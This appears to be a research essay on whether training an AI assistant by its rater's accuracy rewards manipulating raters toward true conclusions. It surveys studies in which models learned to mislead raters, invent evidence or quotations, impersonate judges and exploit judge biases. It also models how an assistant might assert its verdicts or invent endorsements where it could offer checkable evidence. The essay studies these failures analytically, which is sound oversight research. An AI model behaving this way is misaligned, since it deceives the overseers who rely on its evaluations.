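# Whether rewarding assisted-rater accuracy also rewards manipulating raters toward true conclusions

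## Training an assistant by the accuracy of the rater it helps

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then have its outputs rated and train it to produce more of the kinds that rate well. The ratings come from people and, increasingly, from other models. Both kinds of rater make mistakes, especially when the output is long, technical or hard to check, so several research groups have tried giving the rater an AI assistant that points out errors, finds evidence or offers advice. One way to train the assistant is to reward it whenever the rater reaches the correct verdict on a question whose answer is already known.

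### How ratings turn into training

A program can check who won a game of Go or whether code passes its tests. Most of what people want from a language model, such as a summary or health advice, has no automatic check, so somebody has to read the output and say how good it is. The usual way of learning from those opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the version in use at OpenAI. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and paid contractors rate them. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that outputs with a high predicted rating become more likely.

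Developers use a reward model to save money, since training needs far more ratings than people can supply. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether the output is correct, how a hurried human rates it, and how the reward model, which imitates that human, scores it. Developers want correct outputs, but training raises the reward model's score. A model trained this way earns an approval reward, meaning a reward for outputs that the rater likes or accepts, whether or not they are correct.

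Wen and colleagues measured how far approval can diverge from correctness. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After training, acceptance rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for programs, but correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had picked up habits that nobody had asked for, such as quoting selectively, inventing evidence, and writing faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests a rater would think to run.

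Those experiments used small models and tight time limits, but newer work with model raters (usually called judges) finds much the same. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model's approval as the reward. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Well before the end of training, nearly every solution contained commentary in which the model impersonated the judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a judge accepted 70–80% of the answers that untrained models gave to factual questions, many of them wrong. Models then trained with that judge learned to answer every question and never say "I don't know".

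### What a helper can offer

The case for an assistant depends on the assumption that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models to write critiques of summaries. People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them when they had the critiques, and the critiques also helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead.

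Human raters make enough mistakes that an assistant could improve their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people with web access to fact-check single sentences from a Google model. The average rater was right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker scored 87.7% on the same sentences. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that when AI agents carry out long series of actions, reviewing only the output does not reliably catch the errors.

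Assistance can take several forms, from a critique that names a fault to the longer report that Jain and colleagues' assistant produced. They showed raters different parts of that report: search results, word-for-word quotations from web pages, an explanation of what the evidence implied for each claim, an overall verdict, and the assistant's confidence score. Some of these give raters material to check, but raters can only accept or reject a verdict shown alone.

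### The training loop

The rater-accuracy reward trains the assistant on the result that all this help is supposed to produce. One round runs like this:

1. The researchers pick a known-answer task: a question, a proposed solution, and a recorded verdict on that solution, either "correct" or "flawed".
2. The assistant reads the question and the solution, but not the recorded verdict, and writes a message to the rater.
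3. The rater reads the question, the solution and the message, and gives a verdict.
4. A program compares the rater's verdict with the recorded one. The assistant's reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.
5. The learning algorithm makes messages that earned 1 more likely and messages that earned 0 less likely.

Let *q* be the question, *s* the solution, *m* the message, *v* the rater's verdict and *y* the recorded verdict. The reward is 1 when *v* = *y* and 0 otherwise, so over many rounds training increases P(*v* = *y* | *q*, *s*, *m*), the probability that the rater is right after reading the message. The message affects the reward only through *v*.

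Recorded verdicts come from various sources. Mathematics problems have reference answers, but these normally cover only the final result, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty steps can still count as correct, as Kenton and colleagues point out. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and document them. Jain and colleagues collected careful human labels for 1,918 sentences.

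Nor does the rater have to be a person. Reinforcement learning uses up thousands of verdicts, and a weaker model can give them cheaply. Kenton and colleagues had their weaker judge consider each output eight times and averaged the votes. The arrangement is a stand-in for a future in which people, or last year's model, supervise something more capable than themselves. It is a loose one, as they say: their two models have similar designs and similar training data, and the gap between a person and a superhuman system could produce quite different failures. (The same group also trained a critic with a rater-accuracy reward, as a side experiment.)

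Developers would train the assistant to help raters on questions with known answers so that it could later help them on questions without known answers. This assumes that the habits it learns in training will carry over, which the reward does not guarantee.

### One wrong solution, two rewards

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reproduces a solution that illustrates the difference between rewarding a rater's accuracy and rewarding its approval. The task is to find how many pictures three people drew altogether, given that Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly works out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Every line reads smoothly, and the judge, a model almost five times the size of the one that wrote the solution, accepted it with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

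Under an approval reward, the solution earns that 0.82, and training makes similar solutions more likely. An assistant rewarded for the judge's approval of the solution would benefit from vouching for the sum. Under a rater-accuracy reward, the same assistant is rewarded when the rater's verdict matches the recorded one, which is "flawed". It earns 0 if it vouches for the sum and the rater believes it. It earns 1 if it points out that 5 + 8 = 13 and 13 + 28 = 41, and the rater then rejects the solution.

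The approval reward and the rater-accuracy reward agree on sound solutions and are exact opposites on flawed ones. Suppose half the solutions in the training set are flawed. An assistant that talks the rater into accepting everything gets the full approval reward, but its average rater-accuracy reward is 0.5, the same as if it talked the rater into rejecting everything. To do better, it has to get the rater to accept sound solutions more often than flawed ones, which it can do only by using some information about which are which. Even if the rater is gullible, the assistant earns no rater-accuracy reward for getting a wrong solution accepted, provided the record correctly marks that solution as wrong.

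This is a large advantage, because approval training exploits raters' tendency to accept wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that when model judges were given an argument from only one side, most of their mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers. When Wang trained models on a judge's approval, one judge's acceptance rate on fresh problems rose from 69% to 90% while its paired model's accuracy slipped from 61% to 59%. Wang then repeated the training with the recorded answer as the reward, and the same model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. (A smaller model showed no detectable gain under either reward.) This control run rewarded the model directly, without a rater, so it is evidence for the value of the recorded answer but doesn't show how an assistant would treat a rater.

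The rater-accuracy reward also avoids a weakness in how developers have trained assistants so far. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, using contractors' ratings of its critiques. This is still an approval reward, but for the critique rather than the code. They report that style sways the ratings and that contractors struggle to check obscure claims or notice what a critique has missed. The inserted bugs were meant to ease these problems by giving contractors something definite to look for. A rater-accuracy reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the critique. If a critique invents an impressive bug in sound code and the rater rejects the code because of it, the assistant gets 0.

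An assistant's help can be rated more highly without making raters more accurate. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a follow-up in which people had to tell working programs from broken ones without running them. They did somewhat better on average with the trained critic, but the difference was within the noise.

### Non-experts with a model's help

Accuracy with assistance was used as a measure before anyone thought of it as a reward. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which a model's ability at some task lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people try to get expert-quality results from the model without consulting any experts, who only mark the work at the end. One of Cotra's examples was testing whether people with no medical training could get a model to give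 only sound medical advice.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. ("Scalable oversight" means supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors.) They left the model unchanged and used recorded answers instead of experts, so every item was a known-answer task. Participants chatted with a model they knew to be unreliable and chose among four answers. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, here with a five-minute limit.

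| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided, but not as well as the experts. The study had only five participants per task, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each group for doing too well without the model. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors would not. Some accepted false claims because the model stated them confidently and made them sound plausible.

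How participants improved matters more here than how much they improved. Bowman and colleagues credited careful questioning, such as asking about each option separately or demanding a quotation from the story and looking it up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and were less sure. On MMLU, participants who ended with the right answer had taken fewer turns on average (4.5, against 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one), and accuracy was highest where there had been no conversation. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may often have answered the questions they knew and taken the model's word on the rest. This pattern is not conclusive, because hard questions probably also lead to longer conversations, and it did not appear on QuALITY, where prior knowledge of the story was no use. Still, a score of 75.4% does not show which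 method participants used.

Developers do not yet seem to rely on such methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the design question is still open. Under the rater-accuracy reward, the assistant is rewarded when the rater answers correctly, whereas Bowman and colleagues' model was not. The assistant will often be better at the task than the rater, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was, so working out the answer may be the easy part. Its reward then depends on getting the rater to give that answer, which it could do by showing the rater the faulty sum, winning the rater's trust, or exploiting some weakness in the rater's judgement.

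## Why a score on the verdict cannot show how it was reached

An assistant earns the same rater-accuracy reward whether it shows the rater a fault, relies on the rater's trust or exploits a weakness in the rater's judgement, provided these methods lead the rater to the correct verdict equally often. Whether training would push an assistant toward any one of these methods depends on disputable assumptions about the assistant, the rater and the task.

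### Three routes to the verdict "flawed"

Here is a short proof of the false claim that *n* is divisible by 12 whenever *n*² is: "12 divides *n* × *n*. A number that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Both factors are *n*, so 12 divides *n*." The second step holds for prime numbers, but 12 is not prime. If *n* is 6, then *n*² is 36, which is divisible by 12, but 6 is not. The recorded verdict on this proof is "flawed".

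In verification, the rater reaches the verdict by checking relevant evidence or steps. For example, the assistant writes that the middle step of the proof fails for non-prime numbers and suggests trying *n* = 6. The rater squares 6, divides 36 by 12, sees the problem and rejects the proof.

In deference, the rater adopts the assistant's verdict because the assistant gave it. The assistant says "This proof is flawed", perhaps with a confidence figure, and the rater rejects the proof without looking at the middle step. This can be sensible, as when a patient accepts a good doctor's diagnosis.

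An assistant manipulates a rater toward truth when it leads the rater to a true verdict through a bias or a misleading presentation instead of relevant reasons. To get a rater to reject a flawed proof, for example, it might falsely claim that three professors have already rejected it, or that the first line contains an arithmetic error. The rater correctly rejects the proof but learns nothing about why it fails.

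These definitions depend on what persuaded the rater, not on the assistant's intentions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to talk a participant into the correct answer. The adviser may well have believed the reasoning, but the participant still ended up with a wrong reason for the answer.

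Real verdicts often mix the routes. An appendix to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* sorts the reasoning of model judges into four kinds. Two of them, verification and "shortcut" (relying on what another model wrote without checking it), correspond roughly to verification and deference here. In "rationalisation", the judge constructs a plausible derivation for a wrong verdict. In "frame inheritance", the judge accepts the solver's rule and carefully checks the answer against it, but never checks whether the rule fits the problem. On a set of visual puzzles, frame inheritance accounted for 89–100% of the cases in which a judge endorsed a wrong answer.

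### What the reward records

The reward R is 1 if the rater's verdict *v* matches the recorded verdict *y*, and 0 otherwise. Depending on the message *m*, the rater takes one route or another (including ignoring the message altogether), and each route leads to the correct verdict with some probability. The average reward for the message adds these up:

E[R | *m*] = Σ P(route | *m*) × P(*v* = *y* | *m*, route) = P(*v* = *y* | *m*).

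The score averages how often raters reach the right verdict, so it doesn't record what persuaded them. If a counterexample leads raters to the right verdict 95 times in 100, and citing three invented professors does too, both messages earn 0.95. Running more rounds would only measure that 0.95 more precisely. This follows from the form of the reward, whether or not raters are foolish or assistants are devious.

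Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *VeriCUA* when they trained a model to judge whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. The judge could answer from screenshots or first send a second model to inspect the machine. They point out that a reward for correctness alone gives a correct verdict the same score with or without an inspection. They therefore rewarded correct verdicts more, and penalized wrong ones more, when the judge had not inspected. This was possible because the log recorded every inspection, whereas a human rater who squares 6 in their head leaves no such record.

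This pattern is familiar in machine learning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. As long as the coin stayed there, the agent scored the same as one that had learned to look for coins. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in which a model's ordinary performance score held steady or improved while a hidden shortcut became more common.

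*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a judge, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI, that assessed competitive-programming solutions with and without comments from a critic. Another language model reviewed some of the judge's correct verdicts and found that it had done its own checking in 67–82% of them without the critic, but only 16–31% with it. The judge's overall score did not measurably change, so the score alone would not have revealed this drop. A still smaller judge correctly rejected many faulty programs without doing any work that would justify rejecting them, and the reviewing model labelled 30–75% of its correct rejections "lucky". No person checked a sample of the reviewing model's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the first judge's drop from checking most verdicts to checking a minority is harder to attribute to reviewer error.

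### How training settles a tie

If two kinds of message get the same reward, something other than the reward must determine which becomes common. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes this for rewards that can only be 0 or 1. There are infinitely many ways of producing outputs that always get a 1, and all of them tie for the maximum score. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. When that penalty is very small, the ideal solution drops the failing outputs and keeps the original model's relative odds among the successful ones. If the untrained assistant wrote bare assertions four times as often as counterexamples, and both always succeeded, the ideal trained assistant would still write them four times as often. Real models can't match the ideal exactly, and Dymetman argues that they then tend to concentrate on a few successful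 outputs.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find an outright bias toward whatever is already common. In their simplified model, the push that training gives an output is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Of two equally rewarded outputs, the more frequent one therefore gains on the other. (Their equation also implies that the drift dies out once every output succeeds, because none of them then beats the average.)

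On either account, when methods earn the same score, the assistant's starting habits determine which one it uses. An assistant that has already had approval training may well start out asserting more than it demonstrates.

### Asserting the verdict or giving the rater something to check

Exact ties are rare, so it helps to compare the two simplest strategies numerically. In the first, the assistant asserts its own verdict, which is right with probability *c*. The rater adopts that verdict with probability *d* and otherwise falls back on unaided judgement, which is right with probability *b*. In the second, the assistant supplies good material for checking, and the rater is right with probability *q* (earlier, *q* stood for the question).

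Asserting the verdict earns *dc* + (1 − *d*)*b*, and supplying checking material earns *q*. With *d* = 0.9, *b* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.88, the results are:

| How often the assistant is right (*c*) | Reward for asserting | Reward for checking material | Accuracy of a rater who gets an assertion, on items where the assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.952 | 0.880 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.07 |
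| 0.75 | 0.745 | 0.880 | 0.07 |

The strategies tie at *c* = 0.90, and training favours assertion only when *c* is higher than that. The general break-even point is *c* = *b* + (*q* − *b*)/*d*, so it rises as raters become harder to sway (lower *d*). With *d* = 0.75, the assistant has to be right more than 94% of the time for assertion to score higher than evidence. With *d* = 0.6, an assistant that is always right only ties by asserting, and with any lower *d* it scores higher by supplying evidence.

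The last column shows the rater's accuracy when the assistant is wrong. The rater adopts the mistake nine times in ten and is otherwise right with probability 0.7, so accuracy on these items is 0.07, compared with 0.70 for the rater alone. This is over-reliance, meaning that the rater does worse with the assistant than without it on items where the assistant is wrong. Over-reliance is hard to see in the average. When *c* is 0.98, such items make up only 2% of the total. Even when *c* is 0.75, the average of 0.745 is better than the rater's unaided 0.70, so a developer comparing assisted with unassisted accuracy would count the assistant as a success.

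The larger risk arises when developers train the assistant on one kind of question and use it on another. Questions with recorded answers are often ones that a strong model handles well. Suppose the assistant is right on 98% of them and learns to assert its verdicts without evidence. If people then use it on harder questions, where it is right 75% of the time, and still adopt 90% of its verdicts, their accuracy will be 74.5%. With an assistant that had learned to supply evidence, it would have been 88%. Developers could not have seen this problem in the training scores, because assertion was the better strategy on the training questions.

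This simple model assumes that raters adopt true and false assertions equally readily, though an alert rater would reject some of the false ones. It also assumes that unaided raters do equally well whether or not the assistant is right. If the same items are hard for both, 0.07 is too generous. If people and models find different items hard, it is too harsh. Keeping *q* constant is probably the weakest assumption, because an assistant that has misunderstood a proof is unlikely to supply good material for checking it. The advantage of evidence at *c* = 0.75 would then be smaller than in the table. It might not disappear, because, as Jain and colleagues note, search results and accurate quotations may still help a rater when the assistant's conclusion is wrong.

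*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a real example of a damaging item, in which the assistant gave 95% confidence to the wrong answer and listed the right one as a 5% alternative. Two of the three raters who had its help chose the wrong answer. The two valid response times were 9 and 28 seconds. One item and three raters are weak evidence, but nine seconds is too little time to check much.

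### Where manipulation enters

In the same formula, manipulation is another way the assistant can raise *d*. Whether it raises *d* by citing three professors who don't exist or by building an honest track record, the reward for asserting increases whenever the assistant is right more often than the unaided rater.

An assistant that is right 98% of the time could send either of two messages. The first states the verdict and gives a sound counterexample. If 90% of raters adopt the verdict and the other 10% work through the counterexample and are right with probability 0.88, this message scores 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.970. The second contains no evidence, but includes an invented endorsement that raises adoption from 90% to about 96.4%, so it also scores 0.970. Because the scores are equal, the reward gives a developer no reason to choose the honest message, and training on it does not favor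 that message either.

A message can both assert a verdict and support it, and training would not strip the evidence out. In the same calculation, adding the counterexample raises the reward from 0.952 to 0.970, a gain of only 0.018. In general the gain is (1 − *d*)(*q* − *b*), because the evidence affects the score only through raters who don't simply adopt the verdict. If *d* rises to 0.99, the gain falls to 0.0018. The assistant might then keep giving reasons for its verdicts while the pressure to make those reasons good faded.

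### Four premises and their weak points

The prediction that training will produce assistants that assert or manipulate requires four claims beyond equal rewards: the assistant knows the answer, the rater is swayed by assertion, checking takes more effort or is less reliable than trusting, and training leads the assistant to the easier route.

An assistant will probably often know the answer in training. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying mathematical solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so accurately. But people most need help on questions where the assistant is unsure, and on those it may know less than they do. Jain and colleagues found that their fact-checker did significantly worse than human raters on the sentences where it was less confident. An assistant in that position gains nothing from getting raters to trust it. In the example, it gets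 more reward by supplying evidence as soon as *c* drops below 0.90. The premise that the assistant knows the answer is therefore plausible for much of training but doubtful for the cases that matter most afterwards, which is a reason to worry more about the move from training to those cases than about training itself.

Experiments give mixed evidence on how readily raters accept an answer because an adviser asserts it. Jones and colleagues had people answer questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI system that argued for an answer chosen by the researchers. People who never learned the correct answers adopted the system's answer 48% of the time even when it had been wrong in every conversation. In another experiment, in which participants did get feedback, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. These rates are all below the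 0.9 in the example, and they come from conversations in which the adviser could argue, which persuaded people more than a bare statement of the answer did.

Some raters may be persuaded only by evidence. For these raters, *d* is low, and the rater-accuracy reward does what its designers want. The three more capable judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did their own checking in 78–100% of their correct verdicts. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing a judge of the true verdict, the critic learned slowly, possibly because the judge was hard to persuade. But a rater who resists assertion may also resist good evidence, in which case no honest message earns much reward.

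False reasons do not always persuade, even when the verdict is true. In one of the transcripts printed with *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a program was meant to count the grid points needed to fence off a circle of a given radius, but for a radius of 4 it printed 16 instead of 20. The critic correctly rejected the program but quoted a formula that was not in it. The judge traced the code on the sample inputs, found that it passed them, dismissed the critic and accepted the program. Under a rater-accuracy reward, the critic would have earned 0 because its bad argument failed to convince the judge of a true verdict. Such a reward therefore does penalise bad arguments, but only when they fail to persuade.

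Whether the premise about checking holds depends heavily on the task. The rater does all the checking, so the effort involved affects the assistant's reward only when a tired or hurried rater skips the check or does it badly. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of trusting. They suggest that many earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, which left people little reason to read it.

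Their own experiments are also the best evidence that this is not inevitable. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who got an explanation accepted wrong advice as often as people who got only an answer. On harder mazes, where an explanation saved more work, people who got one accepted wrong advice less often. Making the explanation easier to follow reduced over-reliance further. Finding the flaw in the proof about 12 takes some mathematical knowledge, but confirming that *n* = 6 is a counterexample takes only a few seconds and is conclusive. In such cases *q* can be close to 1, and assertion has little or no advantage. There is no such check for a disputed historical judgement or a long experimental plan.

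The premise that training finds the easier route has a mathematical basis. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat reinforcement learning as a kind of natural selection. They score each output for some trait, such as flattery, and define ω as the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. The average level *T* of the trait then changes by

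Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*),

where *s* is an output's score for the trait. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads if outputs that have it tend to gain probability, even if the trait itself did nothing to earn the reward. If the assistant's assertive messages are also the ones that come with correct verdicts, assertiveness will spread.

The equation also allows the opposite outcome. If messages with evidence succeed more often, the covariance changes sign and bare assertion declines. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told a model to give wrong answers and trained it against a judge. The model gradually disregarded the instruction and solved the problems properly, and they suggest that this was the easier way to win. However, in a toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training tasks make it more likely that a general strategy of working out what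 earns reward comes to dominate. An assistant with such a strategy could give evidence to a careful rater and bluff a careless one. We can still largely only guess how often any of this happens. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) argues that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion, and so proposes a way to measure these training pressures.

### Why a rater paid for accuracy may stop checking

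So far *d* has been fixed for each rater. But raters learn too, and a rater whose pay or training reward depends on accuracy has a reason to choose *d* well.

For a rater who faces a bare assertion, accuracy is again *dc* + (1 − *d*)*b*, which rises with *d* whenever *c* is greater than *b*. With *c* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.7, each ten-point increase in *d* adds 2.8 points of accuracy, so the best policy is to adopt every verdict. A rater who also has good checking material should compare *c* with *q* minus the value of the time spent checking. If checking gives an accuracy of 0.88 and the time it takes is worth 0.05 of a correct verdict, the rater does better to adopt the assistant's verdict whenever the assistant is right more than 83% of the time.

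*Verification Required* (2026) uses a scoring rule of this kind for model receivers. The receiver reads a message from a sender who knows some hidden values, then estimates those values. Its score is its accuracy minus a penalty for any verification tools it uses. In the cooperative case, the sender does best when the receiver's estimates match the true values, so a receiver who is certain that the sender is informed and cooperative can only lose points by verifying. A rater-accuracy reward puts the assistant in the cooperative sender's position, because the assistant is also rewarded most when the rater is right. The rater therefore has less reason to check as the assistant gets better at its job.

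An experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows that rewarding accuracy alone can train a rater to stop using its own judgement. They gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 training steps, they tested each model with wrong suggestions and compared how often it chose a given wrong option when that option was suggested and when it was not. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. A suggestion that is right half the time is unreliable, but with four options it is still twice as accurate as guessing. Because the model was very small and saw bare hints instead of arguments, the result is weak evidence about how fast a stronger judge would change.

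People rewarded for accuracy don't necessarily come to rely on a hint the way the small model did. When Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants more for correct answers about mazes, over-reliance went down. The two results are compatible because rewarding accuracy pushes a rater toward whichever source of verdicts is more accurate, after accounting for effort. For the small model, that source was the hint. In the mazes it was checking, since tracing a path settles whether it leads to the exit.

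Feedback matters in a similar way. Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the correct answer after each conversation went on to follow helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Trust in the helpful assistants started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Such evidence would be scarce when training a strong assistant on known-answer tasks, so *d* could stay high. If *d* rises instead, the break-even point falls, the assistant gains by asserting more often, and raters get less practice at checking. A frozen judge doesn't learn, so this feedback loop can't occur, but the assistant can still discover messages that the judge adopts more readily.

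### Indifference and preference

A message that persuades with a lie earns the same reward as one that persuades with a counterexample if both produce correct verdicts equally often. This does not show that the reward favors manipulation. Manipulation earns more only if it produces correct verdicts more often than the best honest message the assistant could have written for the same rater and question. That may be true when hurried raters judge long arguments, but not when careful raters judge short proofs. Even when it isn't true, manipulation that works better than the assistant's current messages can still spread until training finds something better.

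## What happened when models were trained to make a listener correct

Several research groups have trained models with a reward that depends on whether someone else (a judge, reader, listener or receiver, depending on the paper) reaches the right answer. Most wanted models that were better calibrated or easier to follow, and did not set out to test the rater-accuracy reward. Only one of the runs below has an assistant advising a separate, unchanging judge on whether a given solution is correct.

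### A critic rewarded for true verdicts

Kenton and colleagues froze the model that wrote the mathematical solutions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The critic had to support a solution if its final answer was right and refute it if the answer was wrong. Its reward depended on whether the judge then gave the correct verdict. In a parallel run, the same starting model was its own judge and was rewarded for giving the correct verdict.

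The critic improved slowly at convincing the judge but classified solutions successfully in the parallel run, which suggests that its main difficulty was persuasion. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its first assessment.

The judge's stubbornness alone could have this effect. In the earlier formula for bare assertion, *dc* + (1 − *d*)*b*, a higher accuracy *c* adds little reward when the judge seldom adopts the verdict (a low *d*). If *c* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, a critic graded on its own verdicts gains 0.2. A critic graded on the votes of a judge with *d* = 0.1 gains only 0.02, which random variation in those votes could easily hide.

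Evidence may not have helped much either. Because only the final answer counted, a judge that learned of a faulty step might still have had to solve the whole problem to be sure of its verdict. Kenton and colleagues note that solving the problem is much harder than spotting a single error.

The researchers did not analyze the critic's messages in detail. The slow rise in reward could have come from clearer corrections, more confident assertions, or tricks that happened to work on this judge, so the run doesn't show whether the reward favors verification or manipulation.

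Critics in the paper's main experiments learned tricks for persuading the judge. Those experiments used debate, in which an opposing critic is meant to protect the judge from a misleading solution. The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was correct. In preliminary runs, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Kenton and colleagues then penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept training stable. At the 150-word limit, the critic still learned to use bold type and emphatic language. When they weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

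After training, the critic behaved the same way whether its prompt told it to attack or to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post about the work that the word limit may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle flaw.

These tricks are easier to learn when the critic is always rewarded for the same verdict, because anything that makes the judge more inclined to say "flawed" then raises its reward on every problem. Under a rater-accuracy reward, the same trick lowers the critic's reward on every sound solution, so the critic has to save it for flawed ones. A critic that can tell the two apart could do that. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that tricks also carry over well to new problems. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, models trained on recorded answers did much worse on unseen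 problems than on familiar ones, while the gap for models trained on a judge's approval widened only a little. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to a judge having much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to advise a fixed 7-billion-parameter model on a translation task. The advice raised the larger model's score from 31.17 to 38.98, about 70% of the gain from training the larger model directly. However, the score does not measure whether the adviser explained a rule or supplied the words.

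*AdviSD* (2026) also trains an adviser for a fixed model. Its training algorithm uses the final reward to give every word of advice in an attempt the same credit, so a misleading sentence in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the useful sentence next to it. To judge pieces of advice individually, the method adds a second signal from a copy of the adviser that has seen feedback on how the attempt turned out.

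### Readers who had to take the model's word

In two projects from 2024, the rater had almost nothing to go on except the model's message. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to write paragraphs that say how sure it is of each claim. A reader sees the paragraph and a trivia question on the same topic, then divides 100% of probability among the possible answers. The reward is

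R = log *f*(*x*, *z*)<sub>*y*</sub>,

the logarithm of the probability that the reader's forecast *f* gives to the correct answer *y*, after reading question *x* and paragraph *z*.

This rewards honest confidence, which a right-or-wrong score can't do. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the one the model rates more likely is right 60% of the time. If the reader adopts the confidence stated in the paragraph, stating 60% scores −0.67 on average (using natural logarithms) and stating 95% scores −1.23. Under the 0-or-1 rater-accuracy reward, both statements average 0.6, because the reader picks the same answer either way. Training on 0-or-1 verdicts therefore gives an assistant no incentive to admit doubt unless doing so changes the verdict.

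People would have been too slow and costly to use as readers during training, so Band and colleagues built a surrogate. One small model listed the answers mentioned in the paragraph, and another assigned a probability to each. Both had learned from the forecasts of a larger model that was simulating a reader. Because a model in training can learn to exploit a surrogate, the researchers also added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

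R − β log(π<sub>trained</sub>(*z* | *q*) / π<sub>start</sub>(*z* | *q*)).

Here *q* is the request for a paragraph, each π is the probability that a model writes that paragraph, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The trained model gave readers much better-calibrated forecasts than a version trained only to state correct answers, with similar or better accuracy. Results for human readers closely matched those for simulated readers, which is some evidence that the model had not simply found a weakness in the simulated readers. Calibration also improved on science and biomedical questions, and on biographies, a task the model had never trained on.

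Band and colleagues designed their setup to produce well-calibrated deference. They were interested in people who rely heavily on a model, so they told both human and simulated readers to ignore their own knowledge of the answer. When a paragraph lists possible answers with percentages, they describe reading it as simple extraction. In one of their examples, a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne states with 75% confidence that he was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, but gives no source or reason. If the percentages are accurate, readers know how far to trust such claims in general, but not which ones are wrong.

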